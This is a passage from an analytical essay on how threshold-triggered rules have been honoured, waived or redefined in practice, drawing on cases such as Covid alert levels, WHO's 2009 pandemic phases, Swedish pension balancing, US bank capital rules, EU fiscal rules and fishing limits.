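By the end of the month the average had crossed the threshold too. The Dissolve puts the average at 931 cases a day for the week before 3 January. The government stayed at Level 2.5 and restricted private gatherings to four people. On 27 December the health minister pointed to slower growth in infections, according to Bloomberg's *South Korea Holds Off on Highest Alert as Growth in Cases Slows*, although the criterion was the number of cases, not their growth rate. President Moon Jae-in had called Level 3 a last resort.

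Seo's *No Step 3 Increase Without Reversal Rent* reports the fuller explanation the government gave in January. The government said infections in December were spreading mainly through contact between individuals, so closing businesses might not have helped much, while a near-shutdown would have done great social and economic damage. The government may not have known how the virus would be spreading when it wrote the scale, but it had described Level 3 as a near-shutdown, so the expected damage was not new information.

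The wave did recede without Level 3. The average fell to 738 in the first full week of January, and each infected person was passing the virus to 0.88 others, compared with 1.28 in mid-December. The government may well have chosen the right measures, but it had not followed its rule. Because the text of the scale stayed the same, the December decision was closest to a waiver. The government rewrote the threshold in the summer of 2021, when a new four-level scale set the national threshold for the top level at about 2,000 cases a day. Vaccination had begun by then, which was a new reason for a higher threshold, but the government had already shown that it would not act on the old one.

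In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed all three parts of its rule at once. From July 2021 it had advised people to wear masks indoors in any county with "substantial" or "high" transmission. The case threshold for "substantial" was 50 new cases per 100,000 people in a week, and in late February 2022 about 95 per cent of counties were still above it. On 25 February the CDC replaced the transmission measure with "community levels", which depend mainly on hospital data.

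According to the CDC, an official first checks whether a county has had at least 200 new cases per 100,000 people in the past week, then rates it on new hospital admissions and on the share of beds that Covid patients occupy. The worse rating counts. A county below the case threshold reaches the high level at 20 weekly admissions per 100,000 people, and a county at or above it reaches that level at 10. The CDC now advised indoor masks for everyone only at the high level. Planetizen's *CDC Relaxes Guidance to Allow Most Americans to Ditch Masking* pointed out that the case threshold had risen at least fourfold.

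On 25 February, the day of the change, the CDC said that more than half of counties, with about 70 per cent of the population, were at the low or medium level. Advice that had covered about 95 per cent of counties now covered fewer than half. Infections were also falling quickly after the winter's Omicron wave. A week earlier, only about a third of counties had been at the low or medium level, on what appears to be the same new measure. By 3 March, more than 90 per cent of the population lived in such counties (CDC, 2022). The new measure therefore accounts for most of the drop in coverage on 25 February, and falling infections account for the further drop in the following week.

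This is the most convincing case of learning so far. Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *DHS Supports New CDC Community Level Metrics* (2022) attributes the change to vaccines, tests, treatments and widespread immunity. Vaccines and tests already existed when the CDC issued its advice in July 2021, but effective pills did not, and far fewer people had been infected. By the time of the change, a given number of cases put fewer people in hospital, so the old threshold no longer indicated the same danger. The change only loosened the advice, which is a reason for some suspicion, but the CDC made it when the indicator was already moving away from the threshold and kept the new measure when infections rose again that summer.

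Whatever the motives for the change, the new measure also delayed the response to a new wave. Hospital admissions are a lagging indicator, because people usually enter hospital a week or more after they catch the virus. A county that waited for the high level would start masking later than it would have under the old rule, with more people already infected.

### Sweden's pension balancing

Sweden's public pension system has a self-executing consequence, which Settergren (2001), who led its development, describes as an automatic balance. Pensions normally rise each January with average incomes, minus 1.6 per cent. Every year the authorities also calculate a balance ratio:

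$$\text{balance ratio} = \frac{\text{buffer funds} + \text{estimated value of contributions}}{\text{pensions owed}}$$

If the ratio falls below 1, the system multiplies the yearly adjustment by it. If incomes rise by 3 per cent, pensions would normally rise by about 1.4 per cent, but with a ratio of 0.98 they would fall by about 0.6 per cent. The cut takes effect without a vote. Once the system's finances recover, a ratio above 1 raises pensions faster until they are back on their old path.

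The ratio stayed close to 1 until the financial crisis. In 2008 the buffer funds lost 21.3 per cent, and the ratio fell below 1 for the first time, according to the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College (2009). Officials calculated the ratio in the spring of 2009, so it would not affect pensions until January 2010, which left time to change the rule.

On the existing calculation the ratio was 0.9672, which would have cut pensions by about 3.3 per cent. Before the cut took effect, parliament changed the calculation to use the buffer funds' average market value over the last three years instead of their value at the end of the year. That average still included the good years before the crash, so the ratio became 0.9826 and the cut about 1.7 per cent. The government also lowered income tax for pensioners, which made up for part of the loss.

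The automatic balance reduced pensions on schedule, but parliament had almost halved the cut by changing the calculation after it knew the result. On the strict test this is a redefinition. The stated reason was that share prices on one day in December should not decide what pensioners live on. That is a good reason, but it was just as true when parliament adopted the rule.

Unlike Poland's suspension, the new calculation could work against the people it had helped. By the end of 2009 share prices had partly recovered, but the three-year average now included the crash, so it valued the buffer funds at about 810 billion kronor when they were worth nearly 830 billion. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report 2009* gives the resulting ratio as 0.9549, which lowered the adjustment for 2011 by 4.5 per cent. Under the old calculation the ratio would have been 0.9570 and the cut slightly smaller.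 Parliament kept the new calculation anyway, which is consistent with wanting only to smooth out noisy readings.

The rest of the mechanism also worked as Settergren had designed it. The system was back in surplus by the end of 2011, and the Swedish Pensions Agency reported a ratio of 1.0198 for 2013, which raised the adjustment by 1.98 per cent. Pensioners had taken two cuts, the larger one after the rule was rewritten in their favour, and then began to get the money back.

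## Crossings that were declared late or not at all

A trigger can also fail without being waived or rewritten, if the assessor announces the crossing late or not at all. A lagging indicator can delay even an honest and prompt assessor. If the water authority's rule used the lake's average level over ten years, the hydrologist could publish the figure every September and still announce the crossing years after the lake fell below the threshold. A vague threshold can also cause delay. If the rule required cuts once the lake was "seriously depleted", two competent hydrologists could read the same gauge and disagree, and each autumn would look only slightly worse than the one before. The announcement may also harm the assessor's own interests. A hydrologist employed by the farmers' irrigation district, for example, would have a reason to put it off by ordering one more survey.

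Each cause of delay needs its own remedy. If a declaration is late because it relies on a ten-year average, an independent hydrologist using the same average would be just as late. Outsiders can sometimes detect a reluctant assessor by comparing how quickly the assessor declares each stage. An assessor who declares the cheap stages quickly and the expensive ones slowly is probably reluctant because of the expense.

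### The influenza phases of 2009

The World Health Organization (WHO) used a six-phase scale for new influenza viruses. It had just spent 17 months revising the scale when an H1N1 virus, soon known as swine flu, broke out in Mexico and the United States. WHO posted the new version on 25 April 2009, the day it declared an international emergency. The table gives the top three phases as an outside committee described them in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011).

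| Phase | What the virus had to be doing | What affected countries should do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spreading between people well enough to sustain community-level outbreaks | Try to contain it rapidly |
| 5 | Causing sustained community-level outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region | Carry out their national pandemic plans |
| 6 (pandemic) | Doing the same in at least one more country, in another WHO region | Carry out their national pandemic plans |

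The criteria were based only on spread, so a mild virus could reach phase 6. They also contained no numbers for how long an outbreak had to last to be "sustained" or how many cases made it "community-level". The guidance asked for the same response in phases 5 and 6, but some governments had advance contracts with vaccine makers that would take effect at phase 6.

WHO moved quickly at first, raising the alert to phase 4 on 27 April. Two days later Margaret Chan, the director-general, consulted three officers of the expert committee advising on the emergency. They agreed that the virus already met the criteria for phase 5, and Chan announced phase 5 that evening.

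The move to phase 6 took another six weeks. Over the weekend before 18 May, confirmed cases in Japan jumped from 4 to 129, which suggested community spread in a second region. That Monday WHO's member states met in Geneva, and several asked Chan to hold back, according to *WHO is urged to go slow on declaring pandemic* (2009), from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP News. Alan Johnson, Britain's health secretary, warned that phase 6 could set off costly and risky steps, such as switching factories from seasonal to pandemic vaccine, for a virus that seemed mild. He objected to "a mechanistic process" and wanted the decision to take severity into account. Mexico's health minister said people thought a higher phase meant that things were worse. Japan and China also urged caution.

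Japan and Britain had 129 and 102 confirmed cases that day, among the highest totals outside North America, so their outbreaks were among those most likely to meet the remaining criteria for phase 6. WHO made the assessment, but it answers to its member states. Chan told them, "I will follow your instructions carefully", and specifically mentioned the criteria for phase 6. CBS News' *Nations Urge Caution Over Flu Response* concluded that WHO "bent to their wishes".

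On 26 May Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official in charge of the response, said the agency would ask experts whether to change the phase definitions. CIDRAP News' *WHO may redefine pandemic alert phases* (2009) reports that they would consider severity and what level of transmission "really indicates you have spread in the community". When reporters asked why WHO was so reluctant to move to the next phase, Fukuda asked what there was to gain from it. The earlier steps had brought countries attention and resources, but this one might bring extra work, panic and cynicism. The criteria did not include these concerns, though they were reasonable to weigh.

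WHO did not change the definitions. On 11 June, the expert committee unanimously advised moving to phase 6, and Chan declared it. By then there were nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, according to UN News' *Ban stresses preparedness as UN declares global flu pandemic* (2009). CIDRAP News' *WHO declares pandemic of novel H1N1 virus* (2009) called the step "long-expected" and cited growing signs of community spread in Australia, Chile and the United Kingdom.

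The declaration came 24 days after the jump in Japan. Doubt caused some of the delay, since many of Japan's cases might have belonged to a few traceable clusters. But the speed of the earlier steps and Fukuda's answer suggest that concern about the consequences of declaring also played a part. The outside reviewers found that WHO had waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, though its own criteria required less proof.

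Critics accused WHO of removing severity from the definition of a pandemic and hurrying to phase 6 to enrich vaccine makers. They had some evidence for the first charge. Until 4 May, a WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and WHO deleted the phrase without marking the change. Its 1999 plan had also tied a pandemic to the likelihood of serious illness and death in at least one part of the population.

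WHO's 2005 plan listed severity among the factors that could separate phases 3, 4 and 5, but described phase 6 only as increased and sustained transmission in the general population. By June 2009 the H1N1 virus met that description as well as the revised 2009 one. It arguably met the 1999 wording too, since 58 of 899 hospital patients in a Mexican study became critically ill, 41 per cent of those 58 died, and the virus was unusually dangerous to the young. WHO had drafted the 2009 text before anyone detected the virus, so that revision was routine. The change that governments asked for in May would have been a redefinition.

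The reviewers found no evidence that vaccine makers had influenced the decision. They criticized WHO for changing its web pages without announcing it, for keeping the names of its expert committee secret during the pandemic, and for using a "needlessly complex" scale that had more stages than different responses.

WHO (2013) replaced the scale with simpler phases that take account of the disease a virus causes, and told countries to base their actions on their own situation. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes WHO's new highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect on 19 September 2025. It applies when a communicable disease needs a stronger coordinated international response and is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely within several countries, exceeding the capacity of health systems and causing substantial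 social or economic disruption.

Britain's 2009 request is now part of the rules, since strain on health systems is one measure of severity. The words "high risk" also let the director-general act before the damage shows, which removes much of the lag. The new conditions are no easier to verify than the old ones, though. Officials can count the countries that have outbreaks, but they have no similar count for "substantial" disruption.

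### When the world will have passed 1.5 °C

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to pursue efforts to limit global warming to 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level. This is a target and not a trigger, because no set action follows if the world misses it. The agreement also doesn't specify how to measure the warming or appoint anyone to announce the result. It is still a clear example of how a lagging indicator can hide a gradual crossing.

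Copernicus, the European Union's climate monitoring service, put warming at 1.48 °C in 2023, 1.60 °C in 2024 and 1.47 °C in 2025. The average of the three is just above 1.5 °C, though other records are slightly lower. Because temperatures vary from year to year, scientists usually judge warming by a 20-year average. Marotzke (2022), in *How close are we to 1.5 degC or 2 degC*, explains that they date this average to the middle of the period, so an average that ends today describes the climate of ten years ago.

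Suppose a quantity starts at $x_0$ and rises by $r$ a year. Its average over the $N$ years up to time $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\int_{t-N}^{t}(x_0 + rs)\,ds = x_0 + r\left(t - \frac{N}{2}\right)$$

which is the value the quantity had $N/2$ years earlier. The average therefore reaches any threshold $N/2$ years late, by which time the quantity itself has gone $rN/2$ past it. With a 20-year average the delay is ten years, however fast or slow the rise. The speed affects only the size of the overshoot.

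Climate scientists put the current rate of human-caused warming at about 0.27 °C a decade. At that rate, the world will be at about 1.77 °C when a 20-year average first reaches 1.5 °C. If warming slowed to 0.2 °C a decade, the world would be at 1.7 °C.

*A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within…* (Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler, 2025) cites a best estimate of 1.31 °C for human-caused warming in 2023. At an increase of 0.027 °C a year, warming would reach 1.5 °C in about 2030, and a 20-year average would not confirm the crossing until about 2040. The likely crossing date of 2030 agrees with the forecast from POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, which expects sustained warming of 1.5 °C in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The date is far from certain, because the 2023 estimate has a range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C, and at the upper end the world would already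 have passed the limit.

Richard Betts of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, has argued that this delay would cause confusion just when action becomes more urgent. In a University of Exeter statement, he called it "a decade of otherwise preventable delay". Betts, Belcher and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching 1.5°C*, compared indicators by the years in which they showed warming passing 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2 °C. The University of Leeds' *Leaders must agree on how to measure 1.5 °C of global warming* summarises their proposal to average the past ten years with climate model projections or forecasts for the years ahead. This average is centred on the present, which removes the lag. But much of the figure is then a forecast, which a government that disliked the result could dispute more easily than a temperature measurement.

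Another option is to fit a trend line through all the measurements and declare the crossing when the line passes 1.5 °C. The Royal Statistical Society's *The 1.5°C global mean warming target* describes the limit this way. The trend uses only past data, but its most recent part is the least certain because no later readings exist to correct it.

Bevacqua and colleagues take a simpler approach, based on a single hot year. They found that, without very stringent emissions cuts, the first year above 1.5 °C falls within the first 20-year period whose average reaches 1.5 °C. Since 2024 was such a year, the midpoint of that period should fall between about 2014 and 2034. That range is too wide to date the crossing but shows that it is close. A rule with a real trigger could start preparations after a single hot year and wait for the 20-year average before applying the consequence.

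Averages of this kind delay other rules too. A seven-day infection rate lags by three or four days, which matters if cases double every week. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has a similar lag, because the company can measure the pace of progress only over past months.

### Bank capital in the United States

American bank regulation has suffered first from reluctant assessors and then from a lagging indicator. A bank's capital is what would remain for its owners if it sold everything and paid its debts. Regulators set a minimum because capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors, whom a federal fund insures.

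Around 1980, rising interest rates ruined many savings and loan associations, which had lent their money in long mortgages at low fixed rates. The regulator responded by lowering the minimum capital ratio from 5 to 4 per cent in 1980 and to 3 per cent in 1982. It also let lenders that sold old mortgages at a loss spread the loss over many years, and let buyers of failing lenders count "goodwill", the excess of the price over the value of what they bought, as capital for up to 40 years. As a result, insolvent lenders could report that they met the minimum.

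These changes redefined the threshold and the indicator, which kept hundreds of crossings undeclared. The regulator had a strong motive to avoid declaring them, since it also ran the insurance fund. In 1983 closing the insolvent lenders would have cost an estimated 25 billion dollars, and the fund held about 6 billion. Some lenders recovered as interest rates fell, but others gambled government-insured deposits on risky property loans. The eventual clean-up cost roughly 150 billion dollars, most of it paid by taxpayers.

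Regulators of ordinary banks had plenty of power but preferred to use it gently. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sampled 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital standards. *Bank Supervision* (GAO, 1991) found that regulators shared a philosophy of working informally with such banks, and that in about half of the cases neither the capital nor the underlying problems improved. The report concluded that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 cases, and that banks were more likely to improve when regulators took such action. GAO recommended a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to act.

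Congress created a threshold-triggered rule for banks in 1991, called Prompt Corrective Action. The table gives its main steps as they stood in the 2008 crisis. The 8 and 6 per cent ratios are a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets.

| Capital | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| Below 8% | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital, limits its growth and stops paying dividends |
| Below 6% | The regulator imposes further measures, such as forcing the bank to raise money or replace its managers |
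| Equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator closes the bank or takes control within 90 days, unless it documents a better course |

The law addressed regulators' reluctance to act by giving them far less choice, but it left them relying on capital, which is a lagging indicator. GAO had pointed out in 1991 that capital trouble usually began with bad loans, weak earnings or poor management. Congress told regulators to write standards for such matters in a separate provision, which GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) describes, but those standards had no comparable graduated series of compulsory steps.

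A hypothetical bank has 1,000 million dollars of loans, all at full risk weight, and 90 million of capital. Its property developers stop paying, and the loans will eventually lose 80 million. The bank admits 10 million of the loss each quarter, as each developer's position becomes hopeless. After two quarters it reports capital of 70 million against 980 million of loans, or 7.1 per cent, and the first step of the law applies. If it counted the full loss, its capital would be 10 million against 920 million, or 1.1 per cent, already below the level that requires closure.

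More than 300 insured banks failed between 2007 and mid-2011, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Every bank that went through the compulsory steps for low capital before failing caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those from banks that failed without going through the steps. American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels* reports GAO's explanation that capital lags other signs of a bank's health.

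The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), an internal watchdog, reported that regulators had implemented the law appropriately but that its reliance on capital and the speed of the downturn had limited its effect. The trigger may still have done some good, since banks that fear the steps it sets off have a reason to hold more capital, and this benefit does not appear in a count of failures.

GAO considered adding another trigger, such as one based on the quality of a bank's loans, and raising the capital ratios. Regulators later raised some of the ratios, but the steps still depend on reported capital. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 although its reported capital had put it in the best category. Its large losses on bonds did not count against that capital unless it sold the bonds.

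### The case for waiting

Assessors sometimes wait for reasons other than avoiding a duty. Fukuda defended WHO's caution by citing the American swine flu campaign of 1976, in which the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The government stopped the campaign after some of them developed a rare form of paralysis. Fukuda said the lesson was to learn from what was actually happening: "don't put yourself in a hole and leave yourself there". A false alarm may also make people slower to respond to the next alarm.

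Declaring a crossing too early can also cause problems. A regulator that closes a bank on a false reading destroys a business that might have recovered, and merely naming a bank as weak can start a run on it. Anyone who had announced in January 2025, based on one year's data, that the world had passed 1.5 °C would have had to explain a figure of 1.47 °C a year later.

How sure an assessor should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the indicator has passed the threshold, $D$ the cost of staying silent if it has, and $F$ the cost of declaring if it hasn't. Declaring is better when $pD$ is greater than $(1-p)F$, which means when

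$$p > \frac{F}{F + D}$$

If a false alarm and a missed crossing are equally bad, the assessor should declare a crossing once it is more likely than not. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad, a 10 per cent chance is enough. Waiting for near certainty makes sense only if a false alarm would do far more harm than a late declaration. Waiting briefly for a decisive reading can also make sense, but in a gradual crossing the next reading is often as ambiguous as the last.

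In hindsight, neither mistake looks very harmful in WHO's case in May 2009. Antiviral drugs were already on their way to poorer countries, and work on a vaccine had begun. But vaccine was scarce when the first doses arrived in the autumn, so a delay would have mattered if any manufacturer had waited for phase 6 before starting work. The pandemic was real on WHO's criteria, though critics took the vaccine that some countries had left over as proof of a false alarm. That surplus arose partly because one dose was enough when planners had expected two. Most of the alarm that governments feared came from confusing spread with severity. WHO reduced that risk on 11 June by describing the pandemic as moderate, and it could have issued a provisional severity assessment with an earlier declaration.

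An assessor can also reduce the harm a mistaken declaration would do. Chan said on 27 April that WHO might return to phase 3 if the evidence changed, and a declaration that is easy to withdraw needs less proof. In 2013 WHO went further and separated the global phase from what each country should do. A mistaken declaration now does much less harm, so the director-general has less reason to delay declaring a new phase. But the phases are no longer a trigger, since no particular action follows when WHO announces a new one.

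## How often triggers have held

Governments with numerical budget limits stay within them a little more than half of the time. A trigger holds if the stated consequence follows a crossing, but nobody seems to have counted how often this happens across many rules. The partial counts come mostly from public finance and fishing, and their results depend heavily on how a case is defined.

### What counts as one case

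How often a trigger has held depends on how cases are counted, as Medicare's payment formula shows. Counted as a single rule, the formula failed, because Congress overrode it for more than a decade and then repealed it. Counted by year, it held 7 per cent of the time, because it called for a cut in each of the 14 years from 2002 to 2015 and doctors' fees were cut in only one. If the increases of 2000 and 2001 are included, fees followed the formula in 3 of 16 years.

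Counting the occasions on which triggers held makes rules look more reliable if their consequences are minor and frequent. Each 18-hour halt to fracking at Preston New Road counts as a success, while New York's school rule can count only once, although closing every school was a much harder test.

Counting years in breach makes rules with slow-moving indicators look worse, because an indicator that drifts past its limit tends to stay there. International Monetary Fund economists Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* that a country above its deficit limit carries about 58 per cent of its excess into the next year. If the country's deficit normally sits at the limit, a typical excess of 1.9 per cent of GDP shrinks to 1.1 per cent after one year and 0.6 per cent after two, and takes four to five years to fade. A single slip can therefore count as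 a breach several years in a row.

It also matters whether a count measures respect for the limit or action after a breach. Suppose a rule has applied for $N$ years, the indicator was past the threshold in $C$ of them, and the consequence followed as written in $E$ of those. Then

$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{N - C}{N} \qquad \text{execution rate} = \frac{E}{C}$$

Switzerland missed its target for heating fuels in all four of the years that counted and raised its levy after each miss, so its compliance rate was zero and its execution rate was 100 per cent. A rule whose threshold nobody has come near has perfect compliance but no execution rate, because it has never been triggered. Whether a trigger holds depends on execution, while nearly all the published statistics measure compliance.

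### Compliance with fiscal rules

The most detailed record for Europe is the *Compliance Tracker*, kept by the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the European Commission. It compares each EU country's yearly results with four rules, covering the deficit, debt, spending growth, and the structural balance (the budget balance excluding the effects of the economic cycle and one-off items). A deficit above 3 per cent of GDP still passes if the excess is at most half a percentage point and lasts one year. The tracker otherwise leaves out the exceptions that EU law allows, so it measures numerical rather than legal compliance.

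Two IMF papers cover more than 120 economies. Alonso and colleagues compare each country's deficits and debts with its own limits. *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) gives an average across countries.

| Count | Rules and period | Share within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Fiscal Board | Four EU rules, 1998 to 2021 | Slightly above 50% |
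| Alonso and colleagues | Deficit limits, 2004 to 2024 | 53% |
| Alonso and colleagues | Debt limits, 2004 to 2024 | 56% |
| Acalin and colleagues | Fiscal rules, average across countries | About 60% |

The agreement is partly luck, because the definitions differ. Some debt limits apply only from a future date, so a country can be above one today without breaking it. In 2020 more than 80 per cent of countries with deficit rules exceeded their limits, but many had lawfully suspended the rules. Alonso and colleagues therefore measure compliance in three ways: by the raw numbers, by the same numbers with suspensions counted as compliance, and by the judgement of national authorities or IMF country teams.

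Averages also hide large differences between countries and years. Sweden, Denmark and Estonia met the EU's rules at least two-thirds of the time, and France, Italy, Greece and Portugal a third of the time or less. In 2007, the last year before the financial crisis, more than 80 per cent of EU countries were within both the deficit and the debt rule, but growth was holding deficits down without much effort from governments. Compliance with the rules that correct for the economic cycle was much lower that year. High compliance in a boom is therefore poor evidence that a limit will hold, because few governments have yet had to do anything unpleasant to respect it.

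From 2011 the EU treated a country as broadly compliant if it missed its required improvement by no more than 0.5 per cent of GDP. Over the following years, the average shortfall among countries that missed settled at about 0.5 per cent. The tolerance was meant to absorb small errors, but governments seem to have treated it as the new limit.

### What followed a breach

In most countries with fiscal rules, the rule is a cap or target that requires no specific action after a breach, so the 47 per cent of cases above the deficit limit is not a failure rate for triggers. By 2024, according to Alonso and colleagues, only about 40 per cent of these countries had a correction mechanism, up from 4 per cent in 2000. A correction mechanism is a provision that specifies what the government must do after a breach. The 40 per cent counts mechanisms on paper and does not show how often governments carried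 them out.

In the IMF data, an average of 1.6 escape clauses were active each year from 2010 to 2019, compared with 52 in 2020 and 10 in 2024. Between 2020 and 2024, more than two-thirds of the countries with fiscal rules changed them, and nearly half of the countries studied loosened their targets. Acalin and colleagues found that the changes often did not improve compliance once the escape clauses expired. The eight countries of the West African Economic and Monetary Union suspended their common rules in April 2020. The pact that contained the rules then expired, and the members have not formally reinstated it.

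The EU's excessive deficit procedure is one of the few threshold-triggered rules whose consequences someone has counted. By July 2016, the EU had opened 38 procedures, closed 32 of them after an average of four years, and imposed no fines (auf dem Brinke, 2016, *The excessive deficit procedure has never led to a fine*). EU governments have opened at least eleven more since then, and ten procedures were open in July 2026.

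Whether this trigger has held depends on the consequence. Countries above 3 per cent regularly enter the procedure, which gives them a deadline and limits the growth of their spending. No fines have followed, but "none in 38" overstates the failure, because a fine falls due only after a finding that a country has not acted. Spain and Portugal had reached that point when they escaped fines in 2016, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016) records that both got new deadlines. Counting only such cases, there have been no fines in two, which is too few to support a percentage.

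Romania has been in an EU deficit procedure since April 2020. The Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure* lists findings in July 2024 and June 2025 that the country had not taken effective action. In July 2025 the Council gave it until 2030 to correct the deficit. Romania does not use the euro, so it could not have been fined.

The procedure may still work without fines, but the evidence that it does is weak. Auf dem Brinke found that the average deficit was 5 per cent of GDP when a procedure opened, and that almost every country was back below 3 per cent when it closed. However, ministers close a procedure when the deficit is back in line, so low deficits at closing are almost guaranteed. Most of the procedures also began in a deep recession, and deficits shrink as economies recover. As a rough comparison, the IMF estimates that an excess of 1.9 points takes four to five years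 to fade in countries generally, and these countries took about four years to remove an excess of 2 points. The procedure therefore seems to have done little to speed up the reduction.

However, compliance with the EU's deficit rule rose from 2011 to 2013 even though the economy was weak, the only time this has happened since 1998. Most EU countries were then in a deficit procedure or a rescue programme, but investors were also demanding higher interest from indebted governments, so it is hard to tell which pressure raised compliance. Average debt rose from 58 per cent of GDP when procedures opened to 62 per cent when they closed, although the EU's rules also set a threshold for debt.

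### Fishing limits and scientific advice

Governments around the north-east Atlantic set yearly catch limits for each main species, with advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES). When the spawning part of a stock falls below a trigger weight, ICES lowers the fishing rate it advises in proportion. Below a second, lower weight, called the limit reference point, the stock is likely to have trouble reproducing. If even a zero catch would not bring the stock back above that point in time, ICES usually advises zero. Ministers then decide whether to follow the advice, so comparing the limits with the advice gives an approximate execution rate.

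*Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK* (Gilmour and Bell, 2026) compared 79 limits that Britain negotiated with the EU, Norway and other coastal states with scientific advice. A limit failed if it was above the advice. Many limits cover a different area of sea from the stock they are meant to protect, and these could also fail if catches had exceeded the advice in at least two of the past three years and the negotiators had agreed no remedy. The number of limits that passed rose from 26 in 2021 to 36 in 2024 and 2025. For 2026, 31 passed, 46 failed and the assessors could not score two.

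Limits followed the advice more often when scientists knew more about the stock. Where they could estimate the catch that gives the largest sustainable yield, 28 of 59 limits followed the advice. Where data were too poor for that and ICES relied on precautionary rules, 3 of 20 did. This resembles the result of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, in which players contributed less when they did not know where the tipping point lay. Uncertainty may not explain the difference, though, since the poorly measured stocks may differ in other ways, such as being harder to avoid catching.

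Other official figures for the same year are quite different. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the British government said it had agreed over 70 limits with the EU and set those for 18 stocks above the scientists' headline advice, which suggests a failure rate of about a quarter. The European Commission's *EU Fisheries Ministers Agree on Fishing Opportunities for 2026* reports that 81 per cent of Atlantic fishing opportunities were at sustainable levels, in a deal on 24 opportunities that the EU manages itself. Each figure may be correct for the limits it covers. The British assessors' list is broader than the agreement with the EU, and their method also counts a history of overfishing against a limit that otherwise looks sound.

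The 18 stocks with catch limits above the advice included severely depleted ones, for which ministers allowed only by-catch, meaning fish caught in nets set for something else. Cod swim with haddock and whiting, so a strict limit of zero for cod would close the fishery for the others as soon as boats caught any cod. EU ministers said they had set such limits "to avoid choke situations", as WeAreAquaculture's *European fisheries ministers strike deal on 2026 catch limits* reports. An agreed EU–UK text, quoted in the Scottish Government's *Mixed fisheries and depleted stocks*, also allows negotiators to weigh social and economic considerations. The quoted wording does not limit how far above the advice they may go.

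Environmental groups reply that ministers make the exception every year. ClientEarth's *Unsustainable EU and UK fishing limits fail to bring struggling fish stocks* (2025) lists North Sea cod, Celtic Sea haddock and mackerel among the stocks in trouble. In the Baltic, catch limits must by law keep the chance of a stock falling below its limit reference point under 5 per cent. According to Coalition Clean Baltic's *Fisheries Ministers Risk Breaking EU Law, Jeopardising Baltic Sea Recovery*, ministers set limits for herring in the central Baltic and the Gulf of Bothnia too high to meet this requirement.

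Yet the share of overfished stocks in the north-east Atlantic and nearby EU waters fell from 67.5 per cent in 2003 to 31 per cent in 2024, according to a European Commission assessment published by the Council of the EU. Limits can restrain fishing even when they are higher than scientists advise, but stocks take longer to recover. The biologist Rainer Froese and co-authors, quoted in FishSec's *Joint briefing series recommendations on fishing opportunities* (2025), found that 69 per cent of stocks with data in the greater North Sea were still too small in 2022 to produce their largest sustainable yield. They describe an "overfishing ratchet", in which each step from advice to final limit tends to push the catch upwards.

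### Reopening American states in 2020

On 16 April 2020 the White House published criteria for states to meet before lifting coronavirus restrictions. One was a "downward trajectory" over 14 days in either new cases or the share of tests that were positive. In early May the New York Times reported that in more than half of the states easing restrictions, cases were rising, the positive share was rising, or both.

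The newspaper's count may include states that met the criterion, since a state could pass with rising cases if its share of positive tests was falling. The guidelines also did not define how steady a decline had to be, which matters when daily figures fluctuate around a flat line. They were advice, so a governor who reopened early faced no set consequence. The episode is therefore stronger evidence about how readily governments ignore voluntary criteria than about triggers.

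There appears to be no systematic study of how often agencies have carried out conservation triggers or how often governments have let automatic pension cuts take effect. Nie and Schultz examined individual American conservation plans, and the Swedish pension agency's reports cover only Sweden.

### Twenty rules and their outcomes

The table groups the triggers covered so far by what happened at the earliest crossing described for each. It omits the American debt limit, which is a cap, and the 1.5 °C goal, which is a target.

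| Trigger | Earliest outcome | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss heating-fuel levy | Honoured, 2014 | Honoured three more times, then not renewed |
| English fracking limit | Honoured, 2018 | Honoured until a moratorium in 2019 |
| US bank capital steps | Honoured, but behind the losses, 2008–11 | Still in force, with some higher ratios |
| Lake Mead shortage stages | Honoured, 2021 | Honoured at 1,050 feet and redefined at 1,045, 2022 |
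| New York school closures | Honoured, 2020 | Repealed after 11 days |
| Medicare payment formula | Honoured, 2002 | Waived from 2003, repealed in 2015 |
| US deficit targets of 1985 | Honoured, 1986 | Redefined in 1987, repealed in 1990 |
| Polish debt trigger at 50% | Honoured in the first 2013 budget | Waived, then abolished, 2013 |
| US mask advice by county | Honoured, 2021 | Redefined, 2022 |
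| US automatic cuts of 2013 | Partly waived | Caps raised for 2014 to 2021; other cuts still in force |
| US pay-as-you-go act | Waived | Never carried out |
| EU deficit procedure | Waived for Germany and France, 2003 | Fines for Spain and Portugal cancelled, 2016 |
| German emergency brake | Waived or redefined by several states, 2021 | Honoured under a federal law a month later |
| Canada's Kyoto penalty | Waived by withdrawal, 2011–12 | None |
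| South Korea's Level 3 | Waived, 2020 | Redefined, 2021 |
| German sector limits | Waived in effect, 2022 | Redefined, 2024 |
| Swedish pension balance | Redefined, 2009 | Honoured, 2011 |
| Polish debt trigger at 55% | Redefined before any crossing, 2014 | Close to the line again, 2026 |
| US savings and loan minimum | Redefined, with crossings undeclared, 1980s | Costly clean-up |
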